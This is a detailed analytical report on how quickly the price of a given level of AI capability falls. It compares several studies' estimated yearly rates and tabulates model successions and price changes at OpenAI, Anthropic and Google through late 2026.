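This is the source of their headline figure of 5 to 10 times a year. The software estimate is very weak because it rests on 13 data points and its interval extends below 1, which would mean the price rose. The mathematics estimate is firmer, and even the top of its interval implies that the price falls by a factor of only 2.3 in three months and 5.1 in six.

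When Gundlach and colleagues included every model, the factors shrank by roughly a third to two thirds. They attribute this to developers also building models for other purposes, such as speed or abilities that these tests don't cover. A buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model gets the frontier rate, but prices probably fall more slowly for one who stays with a familiar product line, so the frontier rate is likely too high for the same-tier reading.

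They give several reasons for finding a much slower fall than Cottier and colleagues did. They priced whole test runs, so a model that thinks longer costs more in their data. Their data begin only in April 2024, after the steep early declines from GPT-4's launch price. They also had nearly ten times as many models per test, so a single outlier such as Phi 4 has less influence.

### New capabilities get cheaper faster

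Prices fall much faster for new capabilities than for old ones, a difference that an average over all scores hides. When Gundlach and colleagues sorted models into bands by GPQA Diamond score, the price of the top band fell by a factor of 31 a year and the price of the bottom band by a factor of only 1.7. At those rates, a tenfold fall takes eight months in the top band and more than four years in the bottom one.

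Epoch AI's newer study, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), which Roodman and Bye summarize, found a similar pattern. It covers five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill from 2023 onward. Like Gundlach and colleagues, it measures the price of an answer. For each score, it finds the lowest price at each date across models, reasoning settings and token limits. Comparing settings matters because a strong model on a low setting can cost less than a weak model on a high one, as in Denain's FrontierMath example.

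The price fell by an average of 47 percent a quarter, which is equivalent to the 13 times a year in the previous section. It fell more slowly for games such as chess puzzles, at 7 to 10 times a year, and faster for mathematics, at 16 to 19. The time since a score was first reached made a bigger difference than the subject. The price of a newly reached score fell 66 percent a quarter, but after two years it was falling 32 percent a quarter, or 4.7 times a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a capability that nobody else offers, until competition and better technology bring the price down.

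That early rate, about 75 times a year, may be partly inflated by a high starting price, because the first model to reach a score often does so on its most expensive setting, at a cost that few customers would pay for routine work. Still, the top-band figure from Gundlach and colleagues shows the same pattern in a largely separate analysis. The early rate is also relevant to a forecast about one release cycle, which compares the new model with capabilities that are only months old.

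The 2026 study supersedes Epoch AI's own 2025 figures, because it includes reasoning models, counts the tokens they use and has data through mid-2026. It doesn't supersede the estimates by Gundlach and colleagues. The interval around their mathematics figure of 11.7 times contains 13, and their lower figure for science comes from a period that ended in November 2025, before the price cuts of 2026.

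Those cuts may have sped up the decline. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, by the consultant Benjamin Dichter, used Artificial Analysis' measured cost per task and found in August 2026 that a given level of ability cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year before, and that the decline was accelerating.

Prices also fall unevenly on any one test. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026), Epoch AI found that costs on FrontierMath changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026. In the data from Gundlach and colleagues, a model costing 10 cents to run on the AIME problems reached about the score that had cost $1 three months earlier. That is a tenfold fall in one typical release cycle, on a test where the average was 1.8-fold per three months. Such jumps therefore do happen in the market as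 a whole, where the old and new models can come from different companies.

### When a single test sets the bar

All of these studies take the cheapest model that passes a test, but a model can pass one test without being as good as the model it replaces. In the table from Cottier and colleagues, for example, GPT-4 scored 67 on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, in March 2023 at $37.50 per million tokens. In June, a new version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 71 at $3.25. On that test alone, OpenAI had met the fixed-capability reading of the question by releasing a better model at less than a tenth of the price within three months.

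On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, GPT-4 scored 86 and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 68. No cheaper model matched GPT-4 on MMLU until November, when OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo at $15. OpenAI's price for GPT-4's level of performance therefore fell more than elevenfold in three months or 2.5-fold in eight months, depending on the test.

Chance biases the result in the same direction. On a 200-question test, a score of 75 percent has a standard error of about 3 points. If a dozen cheap models have true scores just below the threshold, a few will score above it by luck, and the method picks the cheapest of those. The error then stays in the record, because the lowest price to date can never rise. Denain thinks small models trained on a larger model's outputs do disproportionately well on benchmarks, which would add to the problem.

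Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used a much broader standard, combining 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks into one capability scale and comparing it with 21,024 list prices. The method comes from official price statistics, where economists have long used it for computers. It estimates how list prices vary with capability, then how the price of the same capability changes from month to month. It uses every model on sale, not only the cheapest.

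From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40 percent a year (95 percent interval: 10 to 59 percent), or a factor of 1.7 a year. The average list price of the models on sale rose by about 7 percent a year. The whole decline came from new models that were more capable than the old ones at similar prices, which is a well-documented improvement but not a tenfold price cut.

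Zhu also calculated the lowest price among models above a fixed level of capability, which is closer to what the threshold studies measure. That price fell by a factor of 1.6 a year for models above the January 2025 median and 2.3 for models in the top quarter. The second figure could be anywhere from 1.2 to 4.3 because the capability scores are uncertain, but even the upper end is well below 13.

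Several differences help explain the gap. Zhu used the price per token, so a model that solved the same problem with a fifth of the tokens would look no cheaper. Reaching a bar on a scale built from dozens of tests is also harder than passing one exam, so fewer models qualify through luck or specialization. The period ended in July 2026, before OpenAI's September releases. Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, but the data couldn't show whether it had risen or fallen. Artificial Analysis had counted the tokens only once, in the summer of 2026, and the task prices covered just 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier. This inconclusive result therefore doesn't count against the 13-fold rate.

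The price buyers pay for a fixed capability may fall faster than the average listed price. For 56 models sold in 2025 through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many developers' models, a simpler version of the index fell about 7-fold a year. When Zhu weighted the models by the tokens they handled, it fell about 21-fold. The sample is small and the interval is wide, from 5-fold to 58-fold, but a faster fall makes sense if customers choose the models that offer the most for the money.

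Six of the nine benchmarks that Zhu could check for contamination behaved differently for models released in different years, as they would if newer models had seen the questions. Removing the six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, but under one standard treatment of the scores, it cut the estimated fall in price from 2.4 times a year to 1.5. A benchmark can therefore show which of two models is better and still give a misleading estimate of how much cheaper a given ability has become, and this caution applies to every study here.

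### Rates for a release cycle

The table sets the main estimates side by side and converts each to the length of a typical cycle.

| Estimate | Price measured | Period | Yearly fall | Same pace over 3 months | Same pace over 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier and colleagues | Per token, one test | Late 2021 to early 2025 | 9 to 900 times | 1.7 to 5.5 times | 3 to 30 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier | Per test run | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 times | 1.5 to 1.8 times | 2.2 to 3.2 times |
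| Gundlach and colleagues, top science band | Per test run | Same | 31 times | 2.4 times | 5.6 times |
| Roodman and Bye, average | Per question | 2023 to mid-2026 | 13 times | 1.9 times | 3.6 times |
| Roodman and Bye, newly reached scores | Per question | Same | 75 times | 2.9 times | 8.7 times |
| CatalystNeuro | Per task | Year to August 2026 | 30 times | 2.3 times | 5.5 times |
| Zhu | Per token, broad capability scale | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 times | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |

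The most relevant rows for the fixed-capability reading give the price of whole answers and track recently reached scores. They suggest that the price falls by a factor of two to three in three months and five to nine in six. The lower end of each range is safer because the underlying studies mostly use single tests and pick the cheapest model that passes. A still lower estimate, toward the average declines of 13 times a year or less, suits a forecaster who requires the new model to match the old one across many kinds of work.

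A tenfold fall in three months is therefore three to five times the fall expected from the trend, and a tenfold fall in six months is at most twice the expected fall. These rates describe the cheapest model from any developer, so one company's prices may fall more slowly if a rival makes that model.

### The newest models cost more to run

On the flagship reading, costs have risen. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model held the record on each test rose 3 to 18 times a year. Token prices were generally falling, but the record-holders used many more tokens. In their illustration, the price of running a model falls tenfold, but a 1 percent improvement takes 100 times as much computing, so the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. Their most extreme real case is OpenAI's o3, which cost about $3,000 per task on its high setting in the ARC-AGI puzzle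 test.

A cost that grows by a factor of 3 to 18 a year grows by a factor of 1.3 to 2.1 over a three-month cycle. A new flagship that did the same work for a tenth of the old one's cost would be 13 to 21 times below that trend.

The trend is uncertain, partly because very few models ever hold a record. The frontier samples contain seven data points for GPQA Diamond and five for each of the other tests. The period also includes the arrival of reasoning models, a change that developers can make only once. OpenAI's own figures run against the trend, with GPT-6.2 Astra beating its predecessor on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. A flat or slightly falling cost per task may be a better guess for late 2026, but that would still fall far short of the flagship reading.

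Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how much of the progress in scores was associated with higher spending. They fitted the trend in scores over time with and without holding the cost of the test constant. On GPQA Diamond, holding cost constant reduced the yearly gain for models on the price-performance frontier from 1.30 logit units to 0.68, so about half of the improvement was associated with paying more per question. A score of 50 percent would rise to 79 percent in a year at the first rate and to 66 percent at the second. For the seven record-holders alone, holding cost constant made no difference to the trend, but seven models are too few for a firm conclusion.

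Spending mattered less in competition mathematics and software, where the yearly gain on the frontier shrank by about 15 percent and 19 percent respectively when cost was held constant. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that those skills benefited from reinforcement learning, which doesn't directly make a model more expensive to run. Ord, by contrast, argued that reinforcement learning works largely by getting models to write more. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, mathematics and coding are the most likely areas for a new flagship to improve without costing more per task, and general science questions are among the least likely.

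## What single releases have done to prices

Yearly rates average over many launches by many companies, so it helps to look at individual launches when judging what one company might do in its next one. When OpenAI, Anthropic or Google replaced a model, the price usually barely changed. It has fallen tenfold at least ten times since late 2022, but in most of these cases the reason was that a small new model matched a much larger one on a few tests, or that the old model had been unusually expensive.

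### Choosing the pairs

It is easy to find a tenfold price drop by choosing which two models to compare, so this section counts a pair only if one developer sold both models, both had a public price per token, and the older model was still the latest in its tier when the newer one came out. This rule excludes GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, the likely source of Altman's 150-fold figure, because OpenAI had already replaced GPT-4 twice before GPT-4o mini came out.

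The rule also excludes comparisons between companies. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam at 5 percent of the cost. That is a twentyfold difference in cost, but neither company's prices fell by nearly that much.

Prices below are in dollars per million tokens, input first, then output. Price changes are measured from the older model's launch price and assume three input tokens per output token, as in the data from Cottier and colleagues. If the developer cut that price before the successor came out, the change from the reduced price is in brackets.

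A successor has to be better as well as cheaper to count, so the tables include a test on which the newer model did well. Terminal-Bench covers work in a computer's command line, and ExploitBench covers attacks on software flaws. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) compares OpenAI's recent models using the Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests.

### Direct successors

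Two models appear more than once in this table. GPT-5 replaced both GPT-4.5 and the reasoning model o3. GPT-5.6 Sol had two successors, Astra at the top of OpenAI's range and GPT-6 Sol in the Sol tier. An empty last cell means the pair meets none of the three readings.

| Succession | Release (gap) | Prices | Price change | Newer model ahead on | Readings met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 → GPT-3.5 Turbo | Mar 1, 2023 (93 days) | $20/$20 → $2/$2 | 10 times lower | MMLU | All three |
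| GPT-4 → GPT-4 Turbo | Nov 6, 2023 (237 days) | $30/$60 → $10/$30 | 2.5 times lower | MMLU (level) | |
| GPT-4 Turbo → GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 (189 days) | $10/$30 → $5/$15 | 2 times lower | MMLU | |
| Claude 3 Haiku → 3.5 Haiku | Nov 4, 2024 (8 months) | $0.25/$1.25 → $1/$5 | 4 times higher | HumanEval | |
| o1 → o3 | Apr 16, 2025 (120 days) | $15/$60 → $10/$40 | 1.5 times lower | GPQA Diamond | |
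| o1-pro → o3-pro | Jun 10, 2025 (83 days) | $150/$600 → $20/$80 | 7.5 times lower | GPQA Diamond | |
| GPT-4.5 → GPT-5 | Aug 7, 2025 (161 days) | $75/$150 → $1.25/$10 | 27 times lower | GPQA Diamond | All three, if GPT-4.5 was the flagship |
| o3 → GPT-5 | Aug 7, 2025 (113 days) | $10/$40 → $1.25/$10 | 5.1 times lower (unchanged) | GPQA Diamond | |
| GPT-5 → GPT-5.1 | Nov 13, 2025 (98 days) | $1.25/$10, both | Unchanged | SWE-bench Verified | |
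| Opus 4.1 → Opus 4.5 | Nov 24, 2025 (111 days) | $15/$75 → $5/$25 | 3 times lower | SWE-bench Verified | |
| GPT-5.1 → GPT-5.2 | Dec 11, 2025 (28 days) | $1.25/$10 → $1.75/$14 | 1.4 times higher | SWE-bench Verified | |
| GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 (1–2 months) | $2.50/$15 → $5/$30 | 2 times higher | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | |
| GPT-5.5 → GPT-5.6 Sol | Jun 26, 2026 (2–3 months) | $5/$30, both | Unchanged | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | |
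| Sonnet 4.6 → Sonnet 5 | Jun 30, 2026 (about 4 months) | $3/$15 → $2/$10 | 1.5 times lower | Anthropic's tests | |
| Fable 5 → Fable 5.1 | Sep 1, 2026 (2–3 months) | $10/$50, both | Unchanged | Anthropic's tests | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6 Astra | Sep 3, 2026 (69 days) | $5/$30 → $10/$50 | 1.8 times higher (2.5) | ExploitBench | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6 Sol | Sep 22, 2026 (88 days) | $5/$30 → $2/$10 | 2.8 times lower (2) | Intelligence Index | |
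| GPT-5.6 Luna → GPT-6 Luna | Sep 22, 2026 (88 days) | $1/$6 → $0.10/$0.50 | 11 times lower (2.3) | OpenAI's tests | Fixed-capability and same-tier (neither) |
| Opus 5 → Opus 5.5 | Sep 22, 2026 (60 days) | $5/$25 → $4/$20 | 1.25 times lower | Anthropic's tests | |
| GPT-6 Sol → GPT-6.1 Sol | Sep 29, 2026 (7 days) | $2/$10, both | Unchanged | Intelligence Index | |
| Fable 5.1 → Fable 5.2 | Nov 9, 2026 (69 days) | $10/$50 → $8/$40 | 1.25 times lower | Anthropic's tests | |
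| GPT-6.1 Sol → GPT-6.2 Sol | Nov 17, 2026 (49 days) | $2/$10, both | Unchanged | OpenAI's tests | |
| GPT-6 Astra → GPT-6.2 Astra | Nov 17, 2026 (75 days) | $10/$50 → $8/$40 | 1.25 times lower | Agents' Last Exam | |

Every successor at least matched the older model on some published test, so the forecast usually fails on price. Prices fell in 14 of the 23 steps, stayed the same in five and rose in four, and the median change was a cut of a fifth. In the 15 steps after GPT-5, the median was no change. The two- to threefold cuts of GPT-6 Sol and Luna were therefore larger than usual, and a forecaster who uses them as the starting point for the same-tier reading will be somewhat too optimistic.

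OpenAI's main line of flagships got more expensive for most of the period. In August 2025, GPT-5 cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. AI Model Matrix's *GPT-5.1* lists the same prices for GPT-5.1. VePrompts' *OpenAI* lists GPT-5.2 at $1.75 and $14, and OpenAI charges the same for GPT-5.3. GPT-5.4 cost $2.50 and $15. gentic.news' *OpenAI GPT-5.5 Pricing Doubles to $5/$30 per 1M Tokens* reported the next increase, and GPT-6 Astra doubled the input price again. In 13 months, the flagship's input price rose eightfold and its output price fivefold. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model in this series to launch at a lower price than the flagship before it.

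Customers did get better performance for the money. In the scores that Willison collected at its launch, Astra reached 100 percent on ExploitBench, against 78.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 42.4 percent on a related test called ExploitGym, against 30.3 percent for Sol. OpenAI also kept selling cheaper models, so nobody had to buy Astra. But a forecast of a tenfold cheaper flagship at any point that year would have been wrong by a wide margin.

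Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by two thirds in a single release, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. *AI API Pricing June 2026* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4 at $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, and Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at $5 and $25. The price did not change again until Opus 5.5, ten months after Opus 4.5, when it fell by a fifth. Sonnet cost $3 and $15 from Sonnet 4 through Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 5 launched at $2 and $10, which Anthropic first described as temporary, and Woolf dates the decision to make those prices permanent to August 10.

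Anthropic also made its smallest tier ten times cheaper, but over 14 months. Haiku 4.5 cost $1 for input in October 2025, and by December 2026 Haiku 5.5 cost 10 cents for short prompts. A steady tenfold yearly decline would have lowered the price slightly more in that time. The pair isn't in the table because we can't learn much about one release cycle from prices so far apart in time.

Fable 5.2 brought the first cut to input and output prices at the top of Anthropic's range, lowering them by a fifth to $8 and $40. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* that this put the model 20 percent below GPT-6 Astra. Eight days later, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at the same prices.

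Google's mid-priced Flash models are the clearest case of prices rising from one release to the next. Price Per Token's *Google API Pricing (Updated 2025)* (2025) lists Gemini 1.5 Flash at 7.5 cents for input and 30 cents for output, Gemini 2.0 Flash at 10 and 40 cents, and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 30 cents and $2.50. Gemini 3 Flash cost 50 cents and $3. Gemini 3.5 Flash cost three times as much, at $1.50 and $9 on Google Cloud's price list. Over those four steps, the input price rose 20-fold and the output price 30-fold. Versions 3.6 to 3.8 kept the $1.50 input price and lowered the output price to $7.50, with half off both until the end of 2026. The newer Flash models are much more capable than the old ones, but the increases show that a new model in the same tier won't necessarily match or undercut the previous one's price.

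Gemini 4 did not bring a large price cut either. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on October 28 and released it first to selected cybersecurity defenders. From December 1, Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon each cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, against $2 and $12 for the older Gemini 3.1 Pro on prompts of up to 200,000 tokens. *Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen for everyday coding tasks* (Rojas, 2026) dates the launch of Gemini 4 Hydrogen to November 12. Hydrogen costs the same as Gemini 3.8 Flash at full price.

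On November 18, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented the model as a way to get frontier-level intelligence at a lower cost. Neon costs $3 and $15, a quarter less than Carbon's full price, but a promotion made Carbon cheaper for Neon's first 12 days on sale.

### How solid is the Luna case?

GPT-6 Luna is the only direct successor since GPT-5 to reach a tenfold price cut, but the case that it is ten times cheaper and better is weak on both counts.

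OpenAI charged the old Luna's launch price for only 34 days before reducing it. For part of that time, only a small group of partners had access to the model, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026). GPT-6 Luna was only 2.3 times cheaper than the old Luna at its reduced price.

GPT-5.6 Sol had a reduced price too, but a temporary one. *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, promised $4 and $20 at least until November 21. GPT-6 Sol could therefore count as either 2 or 2.8 times cheaper, depending on whether we treat a promotion as a price. (The GPT-6 prices themselves are permanent, as a spokesperson confirmed to Franzen.)

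It is also unclear whether GPT-6 Luna was better than GPT-5.6 Luna. It scored higher on OpenAI's benchmarks, but Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Sol and Luna* (2026) reported that the only independent measurement available on launch day showed that Luna had got worse and capability was otherwise flat. Artificial Analysis' later figures imply that GPT-6 Sol scored just one point above GPT-5.6 Sol on the Intelligence Index, which is consistent with otherwise flat capability. If the independent measurement is right, GPT-6 Luna was an excellent bargain but does not meet the "and better" half of the forecast.

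### Cheaper models that caught up with dearer ones

Under the fixed-capability reading, the new model can come from any tier, so much larger price drops are possible. These pairs compare an expensive model with a cheaper one that the same developer released later.

| Dearer model → cheaper model | Release (gap) | Prices | Price fall | Level or ahead on | Behind on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 → GPT-3.5 Turbo (new version) | Jun 2023 (3 months) | $30/$60 → $3/$4 | 12 times | HumanEval | MMLU |
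| GPT-4o → GPT-4o mini | Jul 18, 2024 (66 days) | $5/$15 → $0.15/$0.60 | 29 times | MATH-500 | Chatbot Arena |
| Claude 3 Opus → Claude 3.5 Haiku | Nov 4, 2024 (8 months) | $15/$75 → $1/$5 | 15 times | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond |
| o1 → o3-mini | Jan 31, 2025 (45 days) | $15/$60 → $1.10/$4.40 | 14 times | AIME 2024 | SimpleQA |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro → Gemini 2.0 Flash | Feb 5, 2025 (134 days) | $1.25/$5 → $0.10/$0.40 | 12.5 times | Most of Google's tests | Recall from very long texts |
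| GPT-4.5 → GPT-4.1 | Apr 14, 2025 (46 days) | $75/$150 → $2/$8 | 27 times | SWE-bench Verified | GPQA Diamond |
| o1-pro → o3 | Apr 16, 2025 (28 days) | $150/$600 → $10/$40 | 15 times | AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond | |
| GPT-5.5 → GPT-5.6 Terra | Jun 26, 2026 (2–3 months) | $5/$30 → $2.50/$15 | 2 times | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | |
| GPT-5.5 → GPT-5.6 Luna | Jun 26, 2026 (2–3 months) | $5/$30 → $1/$6 | 5 times | | Terminal-Bench 2.1, by 0.9 points |
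| Fable 5.1 → Opus 5.5 | Sep 22, 2026 (21 days) | $10/$50 → $4/$20 | 2.5 times | Woolf's own comparison | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6 Luna | Sep 22, 2026 (88 days) | $5/$30 → $0.10/$0.50 | 56 times (40) | OpenAI's factuality test | |
| GPT-6 Astra → GPT-6.1 Sol | Sep 29, 2026 (26 days) | $10/$50 → $2/$10 | 5 times | Coding Agent Index | Intelligence Index, by 1 point |
| GPT-6 Astra → GPT-6.2 Sol | Nov 17, 2026 (75 days) | $10/$50 → $2/$10 | 5 times | LifeVal | |

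The price fell at least tenfold in eight of the 13 pairs, but this share can't be used to estimate how often that happens, because developers advertise the small models that match large ones and nobody writes up the ones that don't. The table of direct successors is a fairer sample because it follows each line of models through both good and bad cycles.

GPT-4o mini is a typical success. It came out 66 days after GPT-4o and cost 26 cents per million tokens, compared with $7.50 for GPT-4o, assuming three input tokens for every output token. It matched GPT-4o on MATH-500, so customers who needed competition mathematics could switch and save 97 percent. Customers who cared about general quality would have had to accept slightly worse answers, judging by its lower score on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous answers.

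The tradeoff between price and quality was harsher with o3-mini. At its highest reasoning effort, it scored 87 percent on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems, compared with 83 percent for o1, at less than a thirteenth of o1's token price. But on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, it scored 14 percent, compared with 43 percent for o1. A small model has less room to store facts, and longer reasoning doesn't recover facts it hasn't stored. OpenAI sold o3-mini mainly as a replacement for o1-mini, which had cost $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. It was only 2.7 times cheaper than that model.

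Claude 3.5 Haiku appears in both tables, as a fifteenfold price cut here and a fourfold price rise among the direct successors. Anthropic justified the higher price by the model's greater intelligence. The new Haiku rivaled the old Opus on some tests. A forecaster who had predicted that Anthropic's next model would be "ten times cheaper and better" would have been right if they meant at fixed capability and allowed eight months, but badly wrong if they meant within the same tier.

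The largest cost ratio is between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Luna, at its higher effort levels, matched GPT-5.6 Sol on factual accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. The test used real conversations in which users had flagged a mistake. The result far exceeds the tenfold drop that the fixed-capability reading requires, in 88 days and from either baseline, but only on one internal test. There is also independent evidence that GPT-6 Luna was no better than GPT-5.6 Luna, so it would be rash to treat GPT-6 Luna as a general substitute for Sol.

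GPT-5.6 Luna came close, but it became more than ten times cheaper than GPT-5.5 only after a later price cut. In a comparison published by LMMarketCap, Luna scored 82.5 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 83.4, a difference small enough to be chance. Luna cost a fifth as much as GPT-5.5 at launch and a twenty-fifth as much after the price cut on July 30, within about four months of GPT-5.5's release. No new model came out with that cut, so Luna doesn't count as a tenfold drop from a single release. It would just about count if the question were how far the price of a capability falls over a few months.

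### The near miss of September 2026

GPT-6.1 Sol is a useful case because an outside organization tested it and because it came out so soon after GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* says that it "nearly matches" Astra, which by a strict standard falls short of "better". Artificial Analysis scored Sol one point below Astra on the Intelligence Index. The average task on that index cost 72 cents with Sol and $3.26 with Astra, a 4.5-fold drop, slightly less than the fivefold gap in list prices.

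The results look better for coding. On Artificial Analysis' separate Coding Agent Index, Sol at its second-highest effort setting scored one point above Astra for less than 15 percent of the cost per task, a fall of at least 6.7 times. At its highest setting, Sol scored three points lower, two points below Astra. Since more effort produced a worse score, differences of two or three points probably don't mean much, and it is safer to call Sol about as good as Astra at coding than better.

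One of GPT-6.1 Sol's three prices did fall tenfold. Cached input went from $1 per million tokens on Astra to 10 cents on Sol. For coding agents whose bills are almost entirely cached input, the total cost would fall nearly tenfold.

The pair therefore misses the fixed-capability reading by a factor of about two on price and narrowly on quality. A Sol priced at $1 and $5 would have met it. OpenAI instead kept the price and improved the model. Seven weeks later, GPT-6.2 Sol outscored the original Astra on the LifeVal evaluation at about a seventh of the cost, by OpenAI's figures. It also came within half a point of the new Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether code is good enough to merge into a real project, at about a fifth of the cost.

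### What lies behind the tenfold falls

Most of the successes are small models that caught up on particular tests. Developers' price ranges are usually wide enough for a small model to be ten times cheaper. OpenAI's flagship, for example, costs 80 times as much as Luna. The obstacle is quality, and the "behind on" column shows how often the small model succeeded only on certain kinds of work.

In other cases, the older model was unusually expensive. GPT-4.5 was a very large model that cost about 21 times as much as GPT-4o, which OpenAI was selling for $2.50 and $10 by then. The model o1-pro was o1 with more computing power for each answer, at ten times o1's price. And GPT-5.6 Luna launched at five times the price it had a month later, for reasons that involve margin and competition as well as cost. Dividing each fall by that premium leaves the part that owes nothing to it:

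| New model | Compared with | Total fall | Premium in the older price | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-4.5 | 27 times | 21 times, over GPT-4o | 1.3 times |
| o3 | o1-pro | 15 times | 10 times, over o1 | 1.5 times |
| GPT-6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Luna | 11 times | 5 times, over Luna's price from July 30 | 2.3 times |

Without the premium on the older model, the price drop looks like that of an ordinary release. GPT-5 was 27 times cheaper than GPT-4.5 but only 1.3 times cheaper than GPT-4o, which OpenAI had been selling since the year before. The premium wasn't necessarily profit, since o1-pro did use more computing power, but in each case a price that had risen far above the rest of the range came back down.

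A forecaster can check in advance whether the model due for replacement costs ten or twenty times as much as the developer's other models. If it does, a tenfold cut is plausible. In December 2026, the price gaps are smaller. GPT-6.2 Astra costs four times as much as GPT-6.2 Sol, and Fable 5.2 costs twice as much as Opus 5.5. Even if the next Astra launched at Sol's price, it would be only four times cheaper than the current one.

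GPT-3.5 Turbo is the exception. Its predecessor, text-davinci-003, cost the same $20 as the model before it, so its price included no new premium. GPT-3.5 Turbo came out three months later at a tenth of that price and scored higher on MMLU. It was also the best model OpenAI sold to developers until GPT-4 arrived two weeks later, so judged by MMLU it meets all three readings. OpenAI attributed the price to a 90 percent reduction in the cost of running ChatGPT since December 2022. A service that had just grown from nothing to tens of millions of users probably had many easy savings to make, and OpenAI seems unlikely to find as many in a product line it has been optimizing for four years.

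### Counts under each reading

Ten separate releases in the two tables meet the fixed-capability reading, if matching the older model on one test is enough. This is a minimum, since the tables don't include every small model of the period. All except Claude 3.5 Haiku came out within six months of the older model.

| Reading | From the older model's launch price | From its latest price before the new release | Same, since September 2025 |
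|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-capability, on at least one test | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Same-tier | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Flagship | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The same-tier successes are GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5 and GPT-6 Luna, all from OpenAI. Luna doesn't count if we start from its reduced price, so the total is two or three of the 23 direct successions, and zero or one of the 15 since GPT-5.

The flagship successes are GPT-3.5 Turbo, o3 and GPT-5, but o3 and GPT-5 count only under a generous definition of "flagship". GPT-5 qualifies only if GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's flagship. OpenAI did call GPT-4.5 its largest and best model for chat, but its reasoning models were already better at mathematics and science. If the flagship was o3, GPT-5 was 5.1 times cheaper than o3 was at launch, but no cheaper than o3 was after OpenAI cut its price by 80 percent in June 2025. o3 qualifies only if we count o1-pro as a separate flagship rather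 than an expensive setting of o1. Under a stricter definition, GPT-3.5 Turbo is the only flagship success, and it is more than three and a half years old.

The successes are also clustered in time. Seven of the ten fixed-capability cases fall between July 2024 and August 2025. Three of those seven are comparisons with GPT-4.5 or o1-pro, which OpenAI sold only briefly before better and cheaper models overtook them. In the 16 months since GPT-5, the only case has been GPT-6 Luna, based on a single test that OpenAI designed and ran. We would expect a tenfold step on some test a couple of times a year based on the whole period, but less than once a year based only on the months since GPT-5.

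## Where the technical savings come from

Small models that caught up with large ones produced most of the tenfold price falls so far. Whether engineering alone could cut serving cost tenfold in one cycle depends on how large each kind of saving is and how many can arrive together. The cost of serving a task is roughly a product of three numbers:

serving cost = tokens used × active parameters × cost per active parameter

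A model's parameters are the numbers it learns in training, and its active parameters are the ones it uses to process a given token. In an early version of *The Price of Progress*, posted on the forum LessWrong, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues called active parameters the most important factor in the price of serving a model. The arithmetic for each token and the data that chips must fetch from memory both grow in proportion to the number of active parameters.

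### Smaller models of equal ability

A developer can make a small model as good as a larger one by training it on more data. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Running the finished model takes about 2 × N operations per token, so D doesn't affect the serving cost. For any training budget, some balance of N and D gives the best model, but a developer that expects heavy use can choose a smaller N and make up the lost quality with a larger D.

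In Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023), Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson estimated how much extra training it takes to reduce the computing a model needs in use. Using a standard formula for how a language model's errors shrink as its parameters and training text grow, they estimated that a developer could cut the computing per token about fivefold by using about 16 times more computing in training. The model would have a fifth of the parameters and be trained on about 80 times as much text. Another technique, pruning, removes the least important connections and retrains what is left. In the largest models they had data for, which were image models, pruning cut the computing in use about tenfold for five times the training. Their rule of thumb across techniques is that a tenfold cut in use requires 10 to 100 times more training.

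That would be the whole tenfold fall, but the estimate covers the full range from a model designed to be cheap to train to one designed to be cheap to run. Villalobos and Atkinson already expected in 2023 that widely used models would be near the cheap-to-run end, so a successor can use only the rest of the range. Overtraining and pruning also overlap, because both work by reducing the number of parameters. If the old flagship had the best balance for its budget, matching it with a model a fifth of the size would take 16 times the flagship's training budget.

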